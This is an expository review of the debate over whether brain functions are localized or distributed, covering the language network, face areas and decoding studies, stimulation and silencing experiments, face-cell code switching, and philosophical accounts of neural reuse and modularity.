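Language is the localists' strongest case. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, argue that every typical adult has a set of frontal and temporal areas specialized for language, usually in the left hemisphere. They group these areas as a "natural kind" because of how the areas respond and how closely they work together. The areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, during both comprehension and production. Their exact position differs between people but is fairly stable within each person. Damage to them in adulthood causes aphasia.

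Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject this conclusion. They think it implausible that the language network would still understand language if it were removed from the brain, put in a vat and fed text. They also call the method circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it is selective for language.

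The circularity charge is only partly right. The usual localizer selects tissue that responds more strongly to sentences than to non-words, but that tissue could still respond just as strongly to arithmetic or music as to sentences, and experiments can test whether it does. The vat example is also less damaging than it looks, because an area can be specialized for language and still need input from other areas. Fedorenko and her co-authors had already written that the language network works closely with systems for perception, movement, knowledge and reasoning.

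Drijvers, Small and Skipper have a stronger objection, which concerns averaging over words instead of people. *The entire brain, more or less, is at work* (Aliko, Franch and colleagues, 2025) explains it in detail. Suppose a person hears 100 words. Areas near the auditory cortex respond to all of them, while other areas respond only to certain words, such as motor areas to verbs of movement. An area that responds just as strongly, but to only 10 words, has a tenth of the average response and will probably miss the threshold for significance. The resulting map shows only the areas that respond to all the words.

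Aliko and colleagues tested this with published studies, scans of people watching films or listening to audiobooks, and recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Activity appeared in the usual language regions when they averaged over words, but was spread throughout the brain when they looked at particular kinds of word. They conclude that the language regions are partly hubs, which coordinate a changing set of other regions. In their data, these hubs were connected to about 40% of the rest of the brain. This would also explain aphasia, because losing a hub disrupts all the regions it coordinates.

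Activity in motor areas while someone processes a verb does not show that understanding the verb depends on those areas. The hub account is also hard to reconcile with the patients described earlier, who had severe language problems but largely intact arithmetic and reasoning. If the damaged areas were hubs for many kinds of thought, those abilities should have suffered too. Hubs used mainly for language would fit the patients better, but that is close to what the localists claim.

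Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply to the letter, but their original review already contained part of an answer to the circularity charge. Localizers built on quite different comparisons, such as ordinary speech against speech played backwards, find much the same areas. Researchers can also find the network from connectivity alone, by grouping parts of the brain whose activity rises and falls together.

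A much larger study has since tested the connectivity method. Stanford University's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026) reports that Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko analysed 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people. They drew network boundaries without using information about the tasks, and in each person they found a network that responded strongly to language and to little else. When they discarded all the data from language tasks, they found a very similar network.

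A reviewer in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* (2026) asked how accurate this was. The match between the connectivity network and each person's localizer map was only about 0.35 on a transformed correlation scale, where zero means no relationship. The researchers answered that two existing atlases of the language areas match each other at only 0.37. Removing the language tasks made the match worse, but they could not tell whether the cause was the missing tasks or the smaller amount of data.

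These results largely answer the circularity objection. They are weaker evidence against the hub account, because hubs for language would also be strongly connected to each other. The network's weak response to other tasks is better evidence of specialization, but only for the tasks that researchers have tried.

### Where activity stops

In *The tip of the iceberg*, Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) criticize localization in general. They accept that mapping functions to areas has produced substantial results, but think human neuroscience remains too preoccupied with it. Their title fits the usual brain map, which shows only activity above a threshold.

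The same region can look inactive in a small study and active in a large one. Suppose a task raises a region's activity by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The test statistic is roughly this effect multiplied by the square root of the number of participants. With 20 people it is 0.9, and the region looks inactive. With 1,000 people it is 6.3, which is enough to pass even the strict correction that Aliko and colleagues describe for a map with 250,000 voxels.

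Anderson's count depends on these thresholds, because NICAM records only the activations that the original studies reported. Missing weak responses makes regions look more specialized than they are, while averaging over people makes them look less specialized, and we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. With enough participants, many more regions might respond to many more tasks, so the number of tasks per region depends partly on the size of the studies. The strength of a region's response to one task compared with others depends less on sample size, although larger samples still allow more precise estimates.

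## Face areas and overlapping object codes in ventral temporal cortex

Task counts combine many experiments, people and kinds of activity, but vision researchers can keep the task the same and change only the object. The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, helps people recognize what they see, and parts of it respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Researchers disagree about whether those parts process only faces or contribute to a code for all kinds of objects.

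### The fusiform face area

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the temporal lobe, responded significantly more to faces than to objects. The researchers used this comparison as a localizer, marking out the area separately in each person before testing it further.

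Faces differ from most objects in many ways, and the further tests checked whether several of these differences explained the area's response. Two-tone pictures of faces produced a stronger response than scrambled versions of the same pictures, so patches of light and dark alone did not explain it. The response was also stronger to faces than to houses, even though the houses also all belonged to one category. It was stronger to faces than to human hands, even with the hair hidden, so the area does not respond equally to any part of a person. The difference between faces and hands remained when people had to match successive pictures, a task that requires attention to both kinds of picture. Kanwisher and her co-authors concluded that the area is selectively involved in perceiving faces.

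A dedicated face area would also help explain prosopagnosia, in which brain damage leaves a person unable to recognize individual faces. But the 1997 tests compared only the strength of responses. An area that responds twice as strongly to faces as to shoes still responds to shoes, and the tests don't show whether that weaker response contributes anything. The results are also compatible with a proposal by Isabel Gauthier and colleagues that the area serves expert recognition of individuals in any category, and that faces stand out because nearly everyone is an expert on them.

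### Telling shoes from chairs by their patterns

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) proposed that each category produces its own pattern of strong and weak responses across a wide stretch of cortex. If so, the weak responses also carry information, and the cortex that responds most to faces should help distinguish between other categories.

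Six people looked at pictures from eight categories: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled nonsense images. Each person completed twelve runs, each with one 24-second block per category. To keep people attentive, the researchers asked them to notice when a picture showed the same face or object as the one before, usually from a new angle. The analysis had four steps.

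1. Select the voxels in ventral temporal cortex whose responses differed between categories. On average these filled about 23 cubic centimetres.
2. Split the runs into even and odd ones, and estimate every voxel's response to every category in each half.
3. Subtract each voxel's average over all the categories. Without this step, voxels that respond strongly to everything would make all the patterns look alike.
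4. Correlate the pattern for a category in one half with the patterns for the same category and for a different one in the other half.

If the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlates better with the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than with the pattern for shoes, the identification counts as correct. Each pair of categories allows four such comparisons, and guessing would be right half the time.

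In this invented example, four voxels all respond most strongly to faces. The numbers are their responses to chairs and shoes after the subtraction in step 3, so a negative number means a response below that voxel's average.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs, even runs | −1 | −4 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
| Chairs, odd runs | −2 | −4 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Shoes, even runs | −5 | −2 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
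| Shoes, odd runs | −4 | −1 | −5 | −2 | −3 |

The average response is −3 in every row, so a researcher who looked only at the average would find no difference between chairs and shoes. The patterns differ clearly. To correlate chairs in the even runs with chairs in the odd runs, we first subtract each row's average, which gives (2, −1, 1, −2) and (1, −1, 2, −2). Multiplying these voxel by voxel and adding up gives 9. The squares in each row add up to 10, so

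*r* = 9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9

The same calculation for chairs in the even runs and shoes in the odd runs gives −0.8. Since 0.9 is higher, the method correctly identifies chairs. The other three comparisons are also correct, although none of these voxels responds most strongly to chairs or shoes.

In the real data, Haxby and colleagues got 96% of the pairwise comparisons right. When they had to pick the right category from all eight at once, which is harder, they succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. They then repeated the pairwise comparisons with fewer voxels.

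| Voxels included | Correct |
|---|---|
| All selected voxels | 96% |
| Without voxels that responded most to either category in the pair | 94% |
| Without those voxels or their neighbours | 92% |
| Only voxels that responded most to small man-made objects | 94% |
| Only voxels that responded most to houses | 93% |
| Only voxels that responded most to cats | 85% |
| Only voxels that responded most to faces | 83% |

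Removing the neighbours matters because signals in a scan can spill into adjacent voxels. That analysis discarded 58% of the voxels on average and accuracy hardly fell, so the strongest responses cannot be the only source of information. The patterns also do not seem to reflect brightness or contrast alone. In data from an earlier experiment, patterns for photographs of faces, houses and chairs matched those for line drawings of the same categories.

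The result for the face region is weaker than the 83% figure suggests. Accuracy for shoes was 70%, which was not significantly better than guessing, and that figure averages over comparisons with seven other categories, some of them easy. If activity in the region separated shoes perfectly from faces, houses and scrambled images, accuracy on the other four comparisons, with cats, bottles, scissors and chairs, would have to average 47.5% for the overall average to be 70%. The published figures therefore don't show that activity in the face region distinguishes shoes from bottles. The evidence is better for the wider cortex, where Haxby and colleagues excluded the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories being compared and still got 83% to 100% right when comparing only small man-made objects.

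They compare this kind of code to colour vision. Even when neurons that distinguish red from green respond as strongly as they can, the exact hue also depends on small responses in neurons that distinguish yellow from blue. A code that uses both large and small responses can represent a practically unlimited number of categories with limited cortex, whereas an account based on a few dedicated areas does not explain how the brain distinguishes bottles from scissors.

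If nearly all of this cortex carries information about many categories, it is hard to explain prosopagnosia, in which brain damage can impair the recognition of faces alone. Haxby and colleagues left the question open, but pointed out that the lesions in such patients tend to be large, and that nobody had shown the critical damage to lie in the small region that responds most to faces. They also said this region might contain sites that respond only to faces, mixed with others that do not. Their voxels were about 3.5 millimetres across, too large to separate the two kinds of site, let alone show mixed selectivity in single neurons.

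### Decodable information and used information

In 2004 Stephen Hanson, Toshihiko Matsuka and Haxby trained a small artificial neural network to name the category from the 2001 scans, then measured how much each voxel affected its answers. Largely the same voxels mattered for all eight categories. Alice O'Toole and colleagues reported in 2005 that a classifier tended to confuse the brain patterns of categories whose pictures looked alike, as one would expect if objects with shared visual attributes share parts of a code. Hanson and Halchenko trained classifiers on activity from the whole brain in *Brain reading using full brain support vector machines for object recognition* (2008), which is subtitled "there is no 'face' identification area".

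These analyses make it harder to attribute the 2001 result to a quirk of correlations, but they share one limitation with it. Disturbing a voxel in a trained classifier shows whether the classifier relies on that voxel, not whether the brain does. Similarly, a computer's fan noise can reveal that a demanding program is running, even though the program doesn't use the noise.

The four voxels in the example show how this could happen in a brain. An experimenter can tell chairs from shoes by comparing the voxels one by one. But if the next area only adds up their activity, it receives −12 for both chairs and shoes, so the difference is lost and the sum is useful only for detecting faces. The face region contains the information in both cases. Whether that information affects what a person sees depends on how other areas use it, which no analysis of the face region's own responses can establish.

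### Stimulating and silencing face areas

In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) tested this in a patient with electrodes along his fusiform gyri. Several neighbouring electrodes recorded much stronger responses to faces than to other things, and one nearby site responded more strongly to colour. The researchers passed current through individual sites while the patient looked at various objects. At the face-selective sites he saw an illusory face, whatever he was looking at, and at the colour sites he saw rainbows. He reported no other change in the objects. The researchers conclude that some regions are "exclusively causally engaged in a single specific mental process", and warn against assuming that decodable information influences behaviour.

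The patient's own descriptions are less clear-cut. Discover's *Facephenes* quotes the transcript, in which he briefly saw two eyes and a mouth while looking at a box, and something like a sideways cartoon character while looking at a ball. His words don't make clear whether the faces floated on top of the objects or the objects themselves had acquired faces. If the objects had acquired faces, stimulation did change how he saw them.

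Defenders of a distributed code can also argue that the current may have left the pattern for boxes intact. If it had raised the activity of all four voxels in the example by the same amount, the correlations would not change, because a correlation ignores a constant added to every voxel. The extra activity would be processed as a face by the rest of the brain, but the pattern that distinguishes a box from a ball would survive. Real current is unlikely to be so even, but because it is possible, a box that looks unchanged doesn't prove that the area plays no part in seeing boxes.

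A larger study complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate. In *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014) studied ten epilepsy patients, five with electrodes on the right fusiform gyrus and five with electrodes on the left. Recordings revealed 13 face-selective sites on the right and 12 on the left. Stimulation on the right changed how faces looked to all five patients. One of them told the experimenter, "your nose got saggy and went to the left." On the left, four patients saw lights, sparkles or changes in colour, and the fifth noticed nothing. Stimulation on the left never distorted a face, regardless of how face-selective the site was.

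In the right hemisphere, sites where stimulation distorted faces were more face-selective on average, but selectivity did not predict the effect of stimulating a particular site. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) similarly reports that in one patient, stimulating one face-selective site distorted faces, but stimulating two others only a centimetre away did not. A site's strong preference for faces therefore does not guarantee that it affects how faces look. Such a preference alone is poor evidence for a face module, just as decodable patterns are poor evidence for a distributed code.

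The left-side sites may still have a function. Rangarajan and colleagues mention the hypothesis that language has displaced face perception towards the right, leaving the left side with tasks such as retrieving the names of faces. Earlier studies found that stimulation on the left could disrupt naming, but these ten patients only had to look at someone and describe any change. Each patient also had electrodes on only one side, five on the left and five on the right, so the study compared hemispheres across different people.

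Macaques have several small face patches in the temporal lobe, which researchers can target more precisely. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, had monkeys judge whether two pictures showed the same thing while a weak current stimulated a patch. The current strongly distorted the monkeys' perception of faces when it reached the centre of the patch. It did not affect how they saw many other objects, but it did affect some, including apples and cartoon houses. Some of the affected objects did not activate the patch at all.

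Supporters of specialized areas can point out that apples and cartoon houses look somewhat like faces. Recordings from human patients fit this reading. In data from *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025), 39 of the 40 sites on the outer side of the fusiform gyrus that were selective for face-like objects were also selective for real faces. Supporters of a shared code can reply that stimulating a module for faces should not change how an apple looks. Neither view easily explains why stimulation also affected the perception of objects that did not activate the patch. Stimulation evidently can disturb perception that the patch does not normally support, perhaps by spreading to other areas, so its effect on apples doesn't show that the patch ordinarily helps monkeys see them. Doris Tsao, one of the researchers, told Caltech that the results suggested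 a "hybrid" of specialized and general-purpose networks.

Silencing a patch tests more directly what depends on it. Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, trained two monkeys to find a face, a monkey's body or a shoe in a cluttered scene of 24 objects on a touchscreen. They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neurons, into the middle lateral (ML) patch on one side of the brain. Face detection fell by about 11%. The visibility the monkeys needed to find half of the faces rose from 0.37 to 0.45 on the researchers' scale. Detection of bodies and shoes did not fall significantly, and the loss for faces was significantly larger than the change for either. Performance recovered after the drug wore off, and injections just outside the patch had little effect.

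This is good evidence that ML contributes to finding faces. It is weaker evidence that ML contributes nothing to finding shoes, because a widely distributed code predicts only a small loss. In the 2001 scans, the cortex that responded most to faces made up 3.1 of the 22.9 cubic centimetres. If recognizing shoes depended equally on all of that tissue, silencing the entire face region would remove about 14% of the tissue involved. The injections reached only 44% of ML on average, which reduces the figure in this rough comparison to 6%, and a loss that small would be easy to miss.

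Even the loss for faces was modest, which is unsurprising because eleven other face patches remained intact. The loss shrank by about one percentage point each session. The monkeys may have learned to rely on the other hemisphere, or on simpler features that other areas represent.

Silencing one area can also affect the signals other areas receive. In *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* (2022), researchers silenced the middle face patches of two monkeys and scanned their brains. Responses to faces changed in both of the patches further forward, and responses to non-face objects changed in one of them. Signals about objects therefore seem to travel between face patches, but the experiment did not test whether monkeys need those signals to recognize anything.

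### A general code and a switch

The best support for a shared code comes from recordings of single neurons. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) showed macaques hundreds of objects while recording neurons in and around the face patches. The neurons responded to non-face objects to varying degrees, and these responses predicted how strongly each neuron preferred faces. Colour and simple shape did not explain the relationship. A neuron's responses to objects also provided information about its tuning that its responses to faces did not.

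A common model explains how this could work. It describes each picture by a list of features, *f*, and gives each neuron a weight, *c*, for every feature:

*r* = *c*(1)*f*(1) + *c*(2)*f*(2) + ...

Here *r* is the neuron's response, and the weights define a direction in feature space called the neuron's preferred axis. Suppose the only feature is roundness, which is 1 for a chair, 3 for an apple, 4 for a narrow face and 5 for a round face. A neuron with a weight of 2 gives responses of 2, 6, 8 and 10. It qualifies as a face cell because it responds more to both faces than to either object, but its response depends only on roundness, which is not specific to faces. Someone could predict its responses to the faces from its responses to the chair and the apple alone.

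A face-specific code would contradict this prediction. The psychological argument for such a code is that people distinguish noses, eyes and mouths best when they see them in a whole, upright face. One explanation is a gate that allows detailed analysis of facial features only after it detects a face.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested the two theories by estimating each neuron's preferred axis twice, once from its responses to 1,392 objects and once from those to 1,525 human faces. They recorded from ML and from a patch further forward, AM (anterior medial), in three macaques, and used the image classifier AlexNet to describe each picture by 60 features. If the code were general, the two axes should match. When estimated from the whole response, they did not match, and the axis from faces could not predict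 responses to objects at all.

The timing of the responses showed why. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two axes pointed in similar directions, as the general theory predicts. At about 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed in less than 20 milliseconds, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the ML neurons, the response to the most general features reversed for faces. In the roundness example, such a neuron would start to respond more to the narrow face than to the round one, but still respond more to the apple than to the chair. Many neurons also became sensitive to finer details, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin.

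When Shi and colleagues reconstructed faces from the activity of many neurons, late responses were better than early ones for identifying individuals. With only a few neurons, early responses worked better because they mainly encode the features that vary most between faces. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa.

Strong activity alone does not trigger the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without visible heads produced stronger average responses than some faces, yet the neurons kept their original axis. Some degraded faces triggered the switch despite producing weak responses. AlexNet's units, which each have a single fixed axis, showed matching axes for faces and objects, so the mismatch in the monkeys was not just a failure of the method to generalize from one set of pictures to the other.

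This switch could explain why good experiments had supported both theories. A face cell uses a general code while helping to detect a face and a specialized code while helping to tell faces apart. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist who did not work on the study, said the two theories "were looking at the same thing but at different" times. The switch also fits Vinken and colleagues' main result, which concerns how much a neuron prefers faces to objects. The early code would determine that preference, while the late code concerns differences among faces. Brain scans could not have revealed the switch because they blur activity over seconds, and Haxby and colleagues showed each category for 24 seconds at a time.

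The reconciliation is still incomplete. Shi and colleagues also found that many neurons outside the face patches changed axis in response to the objects they preferred, though usually more weakly and less consistently. If the whole region can switch codes this way, the detailed face code may come from a general mechanism that is strongest for faces. Local connections between neurons probably drive the switch, because ML changes before AM and so cannot be responding to a signal from it, but Tsao told The Transmitter that her team lacks "clinching evidence".

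The psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort thinks the switch may not be from detecting faces to distinguishing them, and could instead reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the pictures, so the improvement in identifying faces was shown only in the researchers' decoders. Haxby and colleagues faced the same objection. Answering it would require disrupting the patches only after the first 100 milliseconds and testing whether monkeys could still find faces but no longer tell them apart. Tsao's team plans a different test, using objects in which people sometimes see a face, such as burnt toast and electrical outlets, and predicts that the code will switch only when they see one.

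## What can be said of a region with many uses

Arithmetic appears to use parts of the brain that keep track of the fingers. This is one of the better-supported examples of reuse in Anderson's review, because the evidence comes from both disrupting the brain and scanning it. Researchers who accept such overlaps disagree about what the shared region does. Some think it performs one basic operation in every task, and others think it has only a profile of tendencies. A third group thinks its function changes with context, and a fourth thinks functions belong to whole networks of brain regions.

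### Fingers and numbers

Zago and colleagues (2001) found that multiplying numbers increased activity, more than reading digits did, in a premotor region that seems to help represent the fingers. Andres and colleagues (2007) found activity in circuits that control the hand when adults counted dots. Two other studies tested whether such overlaps matter. Roux and colleagues (2003) applied current to a site in the left angular gyrus, part of the parietal lobe, and disrupted both calculation and the patient's awareness of the fingers. Rusconi and colleagues (2005) used magnetic pulses over the same gyrus and disrupted both finger awareness and the ability to compare magnitudes.

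This doesn't prove that a single circuit does both jobs. The premotor and parietal sites are some distance apart, and stimulation can affect separate but neighbouring groups of neurons. If one circuit does serve both, Brian Butterworth suggested that the overlap develops because children count on their fingers. Marcie Penner-Wilger and Anderson suggest instead that the finger circuit has a structure that is useful for numbers, such as an array of slots that each store one item. Studying people who never counted on their fingers could help decide between these explanations, because Butterworth's implies that they should show little overlap, whereas a useful array would exist even without finger counting.

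### One working for every use

Anderson (2007), in *Massive redeployment, exaptation, and the functional integration of cognitive operations*, asks whether a brain region is dedicated to one function and whether it does the same thing every time it is active. On his definitions, a strict localist answers yes to both questions and a holist answers no to both. Anderson's own view is that a region serves more than one function but does the same thing each time. The finger circuit would then have one working, such as storing items in an array, and at least two uses.

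He admits that he has no direct evidence for constant workings. His main reason for believing in them is an analogy with machines. A gear or a circuit board does the same thing whenever energy reaches it, unless someone changes its configuration. If the number, strength and arrangement of a neural circuit's connections determine what it does, the circuit should also do the same thing as long as those connections stay the same. Identical circuits in two phones might serve different purposes, but they would perform the same operation.

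The analogy proves less than it seems to. A pocket calculator adds or multiplies depending on which key someone presses, though its wiring never changes. It has a single function only if we count the keys as inputs along with the numbers, and by that standard anything with fixed wiring has only one function. Brain circuits can also change what they do faster than new connections can grow. The macaque face neurons described earlier switched codes in less than 20 milliseconds.

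Cathy Price and Karl Friston reached a similar view in 2005 by a different route, as Klein (2012) describes in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. Part of the left fusiform gyrus responds more to words than to checkerboards, so researchers had named it the visual word form area. But it is also active when people name pictures or patches of colour, and when they read braille. Price and Friston concluded that the name was too specific and proposed "sensorimotor integration" as the region's function, because all these tasks combine perception with action. If every region had a label that fitted all its activity, researchers could infer function from activity and predict activity from function.

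### When a description is too general

Klein objects that sensorimotor integration happens in nearly all of the cortex. The label therefore can't explain why reading activates this region and not another, and it is hard to think of a theory of reading it would rule out. He compares the region to a piston in a truck with an engine brake. Normally the piston compresses fuel and air until they ignite, and passes the power to the crankshaft. When the engine brake is on, the piston uses power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. Klein describes both uses in general terms by saying that the piston speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps it steady, but he points out that this is true of everything under the hood.

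De Brigard and Gessell, in *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, make the same objection to a 2018 proposal by Genon and colleagues, who want to pool thousands of studies to find the one operation behind each region's many uses. Genon and colleagues suggest "task engagement maintenance" for the anterior insula, a label that has to cover the region's activity in studies of sustained attention, regret and the motivation to eat. De Brigard and Gessell also doubt that more data will narrow the options. Forty years ago there were only a couple of computational models of the hippocampus, and now there are whole volumes about models of it for a single family of behaviours.

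The best reply is that a description can be abstract without being vague. Klein himself gives the example of a Fourier transform, a subroutine that separates a signal into its frequencies. Image software uses it to find details it can discard, and audio software uses it to separate channels. The same description covers both uses and still specifies exactly which output follows from each input. The piston also has a better general description, which is that it transfers force between the gas in its cylinder and the crankshaft. This is true in both modes and false of the battery and the radiator. It doesn't specify whether the truck speeds up or slows down, but that depends on the valves and the ignition, and a component's working isn't supposed to determine it.

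Some models of the hippocampus come close to this standard, though De Brigard and Gessell regard these successes as exceptions. They mention a 2017 model that treats the hippocampus as a predictive map, which reconciles the theory that it maps space with the theory that it predicts rewards. A 2020 model unifies its roles in mapping and in remembering relations.

A region's working also has to distinguish it from other regions. In *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, Burnston (2016) calls the search for a single computation per region "computational absolutism". In an essay for iCog, he argues that the most general computations in neuroscience apply to virtually every brain area, so they can't be what sets any one area apart. "Storage array" is a more specific description, but it is incomplete until someone specifies how many items the array holds and in what form.

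### A profile of tendencies

Anderson later stopped insisting that every region has its own computation. *After Phrenology* (2014) proposes describing groups of neurons by their "dispositional tendencies", since a region takes on different roles with different partner regions. The functional fingerprints described earlier can measure these tendencies. On this view, the finger circuit would be a region that is often active in finger and number tasks and less often in others.

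This avoids vague labels, but a fingerprint must be corrected for the number of experiments in each domain before it can predict anything. Suppose a database contains 300 experiments on finger movement and 100 on arithmetic, and a region is active in 30 of each. The two domains contribute equally to the uncorrected fingerprint, even though the region responded in 10% of the finger experiments and 30% of the arithmetic ones. Anderson corrected for this in 2007 by scaling each domain to the same number of tasks. A corrected fingerprint implies that a new arithmetic task is more likely to activate the region than a new finger task. A very different fingerprint from a second large set of experiments would refute this, though a single failed prediction would not.

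Fingerprints also don't explain why the uses overlap. If the region turned out to serve fingers and music but not numbers, its fingerprint would simply record those uses instead.

### A function for each context

Contextualists think a region can have a definite function in each context without having the same function in every context. Burnston's main example, in *Getting over Atomism*, is MT, a visual area that textbooks describe as representing motion. About 94% of its cells are selective for depth as well as motion, and stimulating the area can change an animal's judgments of depth. Dividing MT into smaller parts would not separate the two functions, because the same cells take part in both. Burnston therefore describes MT by listing its functions and the contexts in which it performs them. Another visual area, V4, also represents depth and some kinds of motion, but in different contexts,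 so the lists still distinguish the two areas.

*Context and Neural Function* (Barack, 2024) discusses a more dramatic case in rats. Reynolds and Berridge (2008) injected the nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in motivation, with a drug that disrupts excitatory signals, then put the rats in either quiet, home-like surroundings or noisy ones. At many sites in the middle of the structure, the drug made the rats eat and drink in the quiet surroundings but behave fearfully in the noisy ones. In both surroundings, injections at the front end produced desire and injections at the back end produced dread.

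Barack thinks a region could keep the same functions in such cases, because being able to perform a function is different from performing it. A site in the middle could always be able to generate desire in quiet places and dread in noisy ones, just as a piston can still brake while the truck is accelerating. Burnston answers this kind of objection by saying that neuroscientists want to know what a region contributes to behaviour, which varies with context. Barack replies that they also want generalizations, which require functions that a region has even when it isn't performing them.

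Much of this dispute is about wording, since both philosophers could list the same functions and contexts. Barack's distinction is more useful when that list changes. A stroke, for instance, can change what a region is able to do in any context, which is different from a healthy region responding to noise.

Klein explains how contextualists can make predictions. If a region has a certain function in one context and is active during a new task that belongs to that context, researchers can infer that it is performing the same function. This works only if they classify tasks correctly. For tasks outside the known contexts, Burnston lists three possibilities: the region contributes nothing, does something it is already known to do, or does something new. He recommends first assuming that it does something already known.

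Those three possibilities cover every result, so experiments can refute particular claims, such as the claim that MT represents depth in stationary scenes, but not contextualism in general. Burnston accepts this because he thinks known functions should guide research but need not provide laws.

### Networks before regions

The context that matters to Klein is the other brain regions working with this one. He thinks neuroscientists have been too quick to assign functions to regions, and should first find out which tasks use the same networks. He cites a 2010 analysis in which Lenartowicz and colleagues gathered studies of four supposed components of mental control: selecting a response, inhibiting a response, switching tasks and working memory. They tested how well a classifier could use patterns of brain activity to tell the components apart. Task switching was the hardest to distinguish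 from the others, which suggests that it may not be a separate ability. The patterns also overlapped, so the researchers could not assign any component to a region of its own.

Klein still expects each region to make a distinctive contribution. On a stronger view, which De Brigard and Gessell associate with the 2013 fingerprint study by Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa, the basic unit is probably a network spread across the brain. Researchers would identify these units by how parts of the brain connect and work together, without assuming that each unit is one continuous piece of tissue. Anderson had already found that different task domains use overlapping regions but differ in which regions are active together. Anderson's *Précis of After Phrenology* (2016) describes these groupings as overlapping coalitions, with each part joining different coalitions at different times. For example, finger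 awareness and arithmetic might both use the angular gyrus but combine it with different regions.

However, networks can have several uses too. If one network serves both arithmetic and reading, we have to ask what that network does, and all the same answers are possible as for a region.

### Trying the answers on a new task

Suppose people have to remember which of five lights flashed, without counting the lights or using their fingers. Researchers scan their brains, then disrupt the finger circuit with magnetic pulses.

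| Proposed answer | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One working (a storage array) | The pulses impair memory for the lights | Memory is unaffected, although the task needs this array |
| A profile of tendencies | The circuit is active about as often as in earlier memory tasks | Activity is much more or less common across many new memory tasks |
| A function for each context | The circuit probably does something it already does elsewhere | Its function differs between tasks in the same context |
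| Networks have the functions | The effect depends on which regions the circuit is working with | Its contribution is the same whichever regions it works with |

The storage array hypothesis makes the riskiest prediction, so a positive result would support it the most. A contextualist could add the lights to the list of contexts afterwards, but would have had no particular reason to expect the impairment.

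A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the task might not need this array if another part of the brain can store the lights. Researchers also often disagree about what a task measures. De Brigard and Gessell give the example of the n-back task, a standard test of working memory in which people watch a series of items and report when one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. In one study, people's scores on it did not correlate with their ability to repeat digits backwards, another standard test.

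Some of these answers can be compatible. Hensel, in *Poetic justice*, argues that Price and Friston's view does not really conflict with Klein's. The piston supports this, since it has a constant working and does different things for the truck in different contexts. McCaffrey (2015), in *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape*, argues that brain areas, like genes and organs, have multiple functions in different ways, so neuroscientists need different strategies for mapping them. This fits the examples so far. Researchers can divide Broca's area into parts with different functions, but this fails for MT, and the hippocampus may have a general working. The risk is that researchers will choose whichever strategy suits the results they already have. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance what kind of evidence calls for each strategy.

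### Mechanisms and modules

A mechanistic explanation explains what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how they are organized. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2016 that assigning several functions to one part violates the specialization that mechanisms require. Others have argued that in highly interconnected systems, properties of the overall pattern of connections, such as the average number of steps between any two points, explain behaviour, and the individual parts do not.

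Burnston thinks these arguments refute only what he calls atomism. An atomist describes what each part does, referring as little as possible to the rest of the system, then combines those descriptions to explain the whole. Reuse is a problem for this approach, but an engine brake is clearly a mechanism even though its pistons have a second function and their effect depends on the valves. One can explain such a mechanism by identifying what each part does in one context and then showing how the arrangement changes in another.

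For the brain, this means explaining how the right function occurs at the right time. Burnston's main candidate is multiplexing, in which the same cells carry different signals by linking their firing to different background rhythms. If some cells fire equally often in response to light and dark, their firing rate alone can't distinguish the two. But if the response to light follows a fast rhythm and the response to dark a slow one, another area could use the rhythms to tell them apart. A shared finger circuit could, in principle, keep fingers and numbers separate in the same way. Burnston says his examples show only that complexity does not rule out mechanistic explanation, and that some systems may still resist it. Anderson wants to revise the standard account of such explanations, according to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, where he works.

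Reuse is a bigger problem for modularity. The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "module" loosely, to mean a part of the mind that can vary independently of the others, like a component of a hi-fi system. He thinks modules can still share some parts. Anderson replies that hi-fi components might share an amplifier, but brain functions seem to share the equivalent of knobs and transistors. This would make the brain more like a boom box, in which changing a chip to improve the radio might also affect the tape player.

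Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, attributes the debate's lack of progress partly to disagreement about how to show that a module exists, and suggests studying the mind's architecture with network science instead. John Zerilli argued in 2019 that, given the evidence for reuse, the only modules are likely to be very small units, such as cortical columns (narrow groups of neurons running through the depth of the cortex). Each might perform its own operation, but nothing as large as language or arithmetic would be a module.

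## Parts that transformers share between tasks

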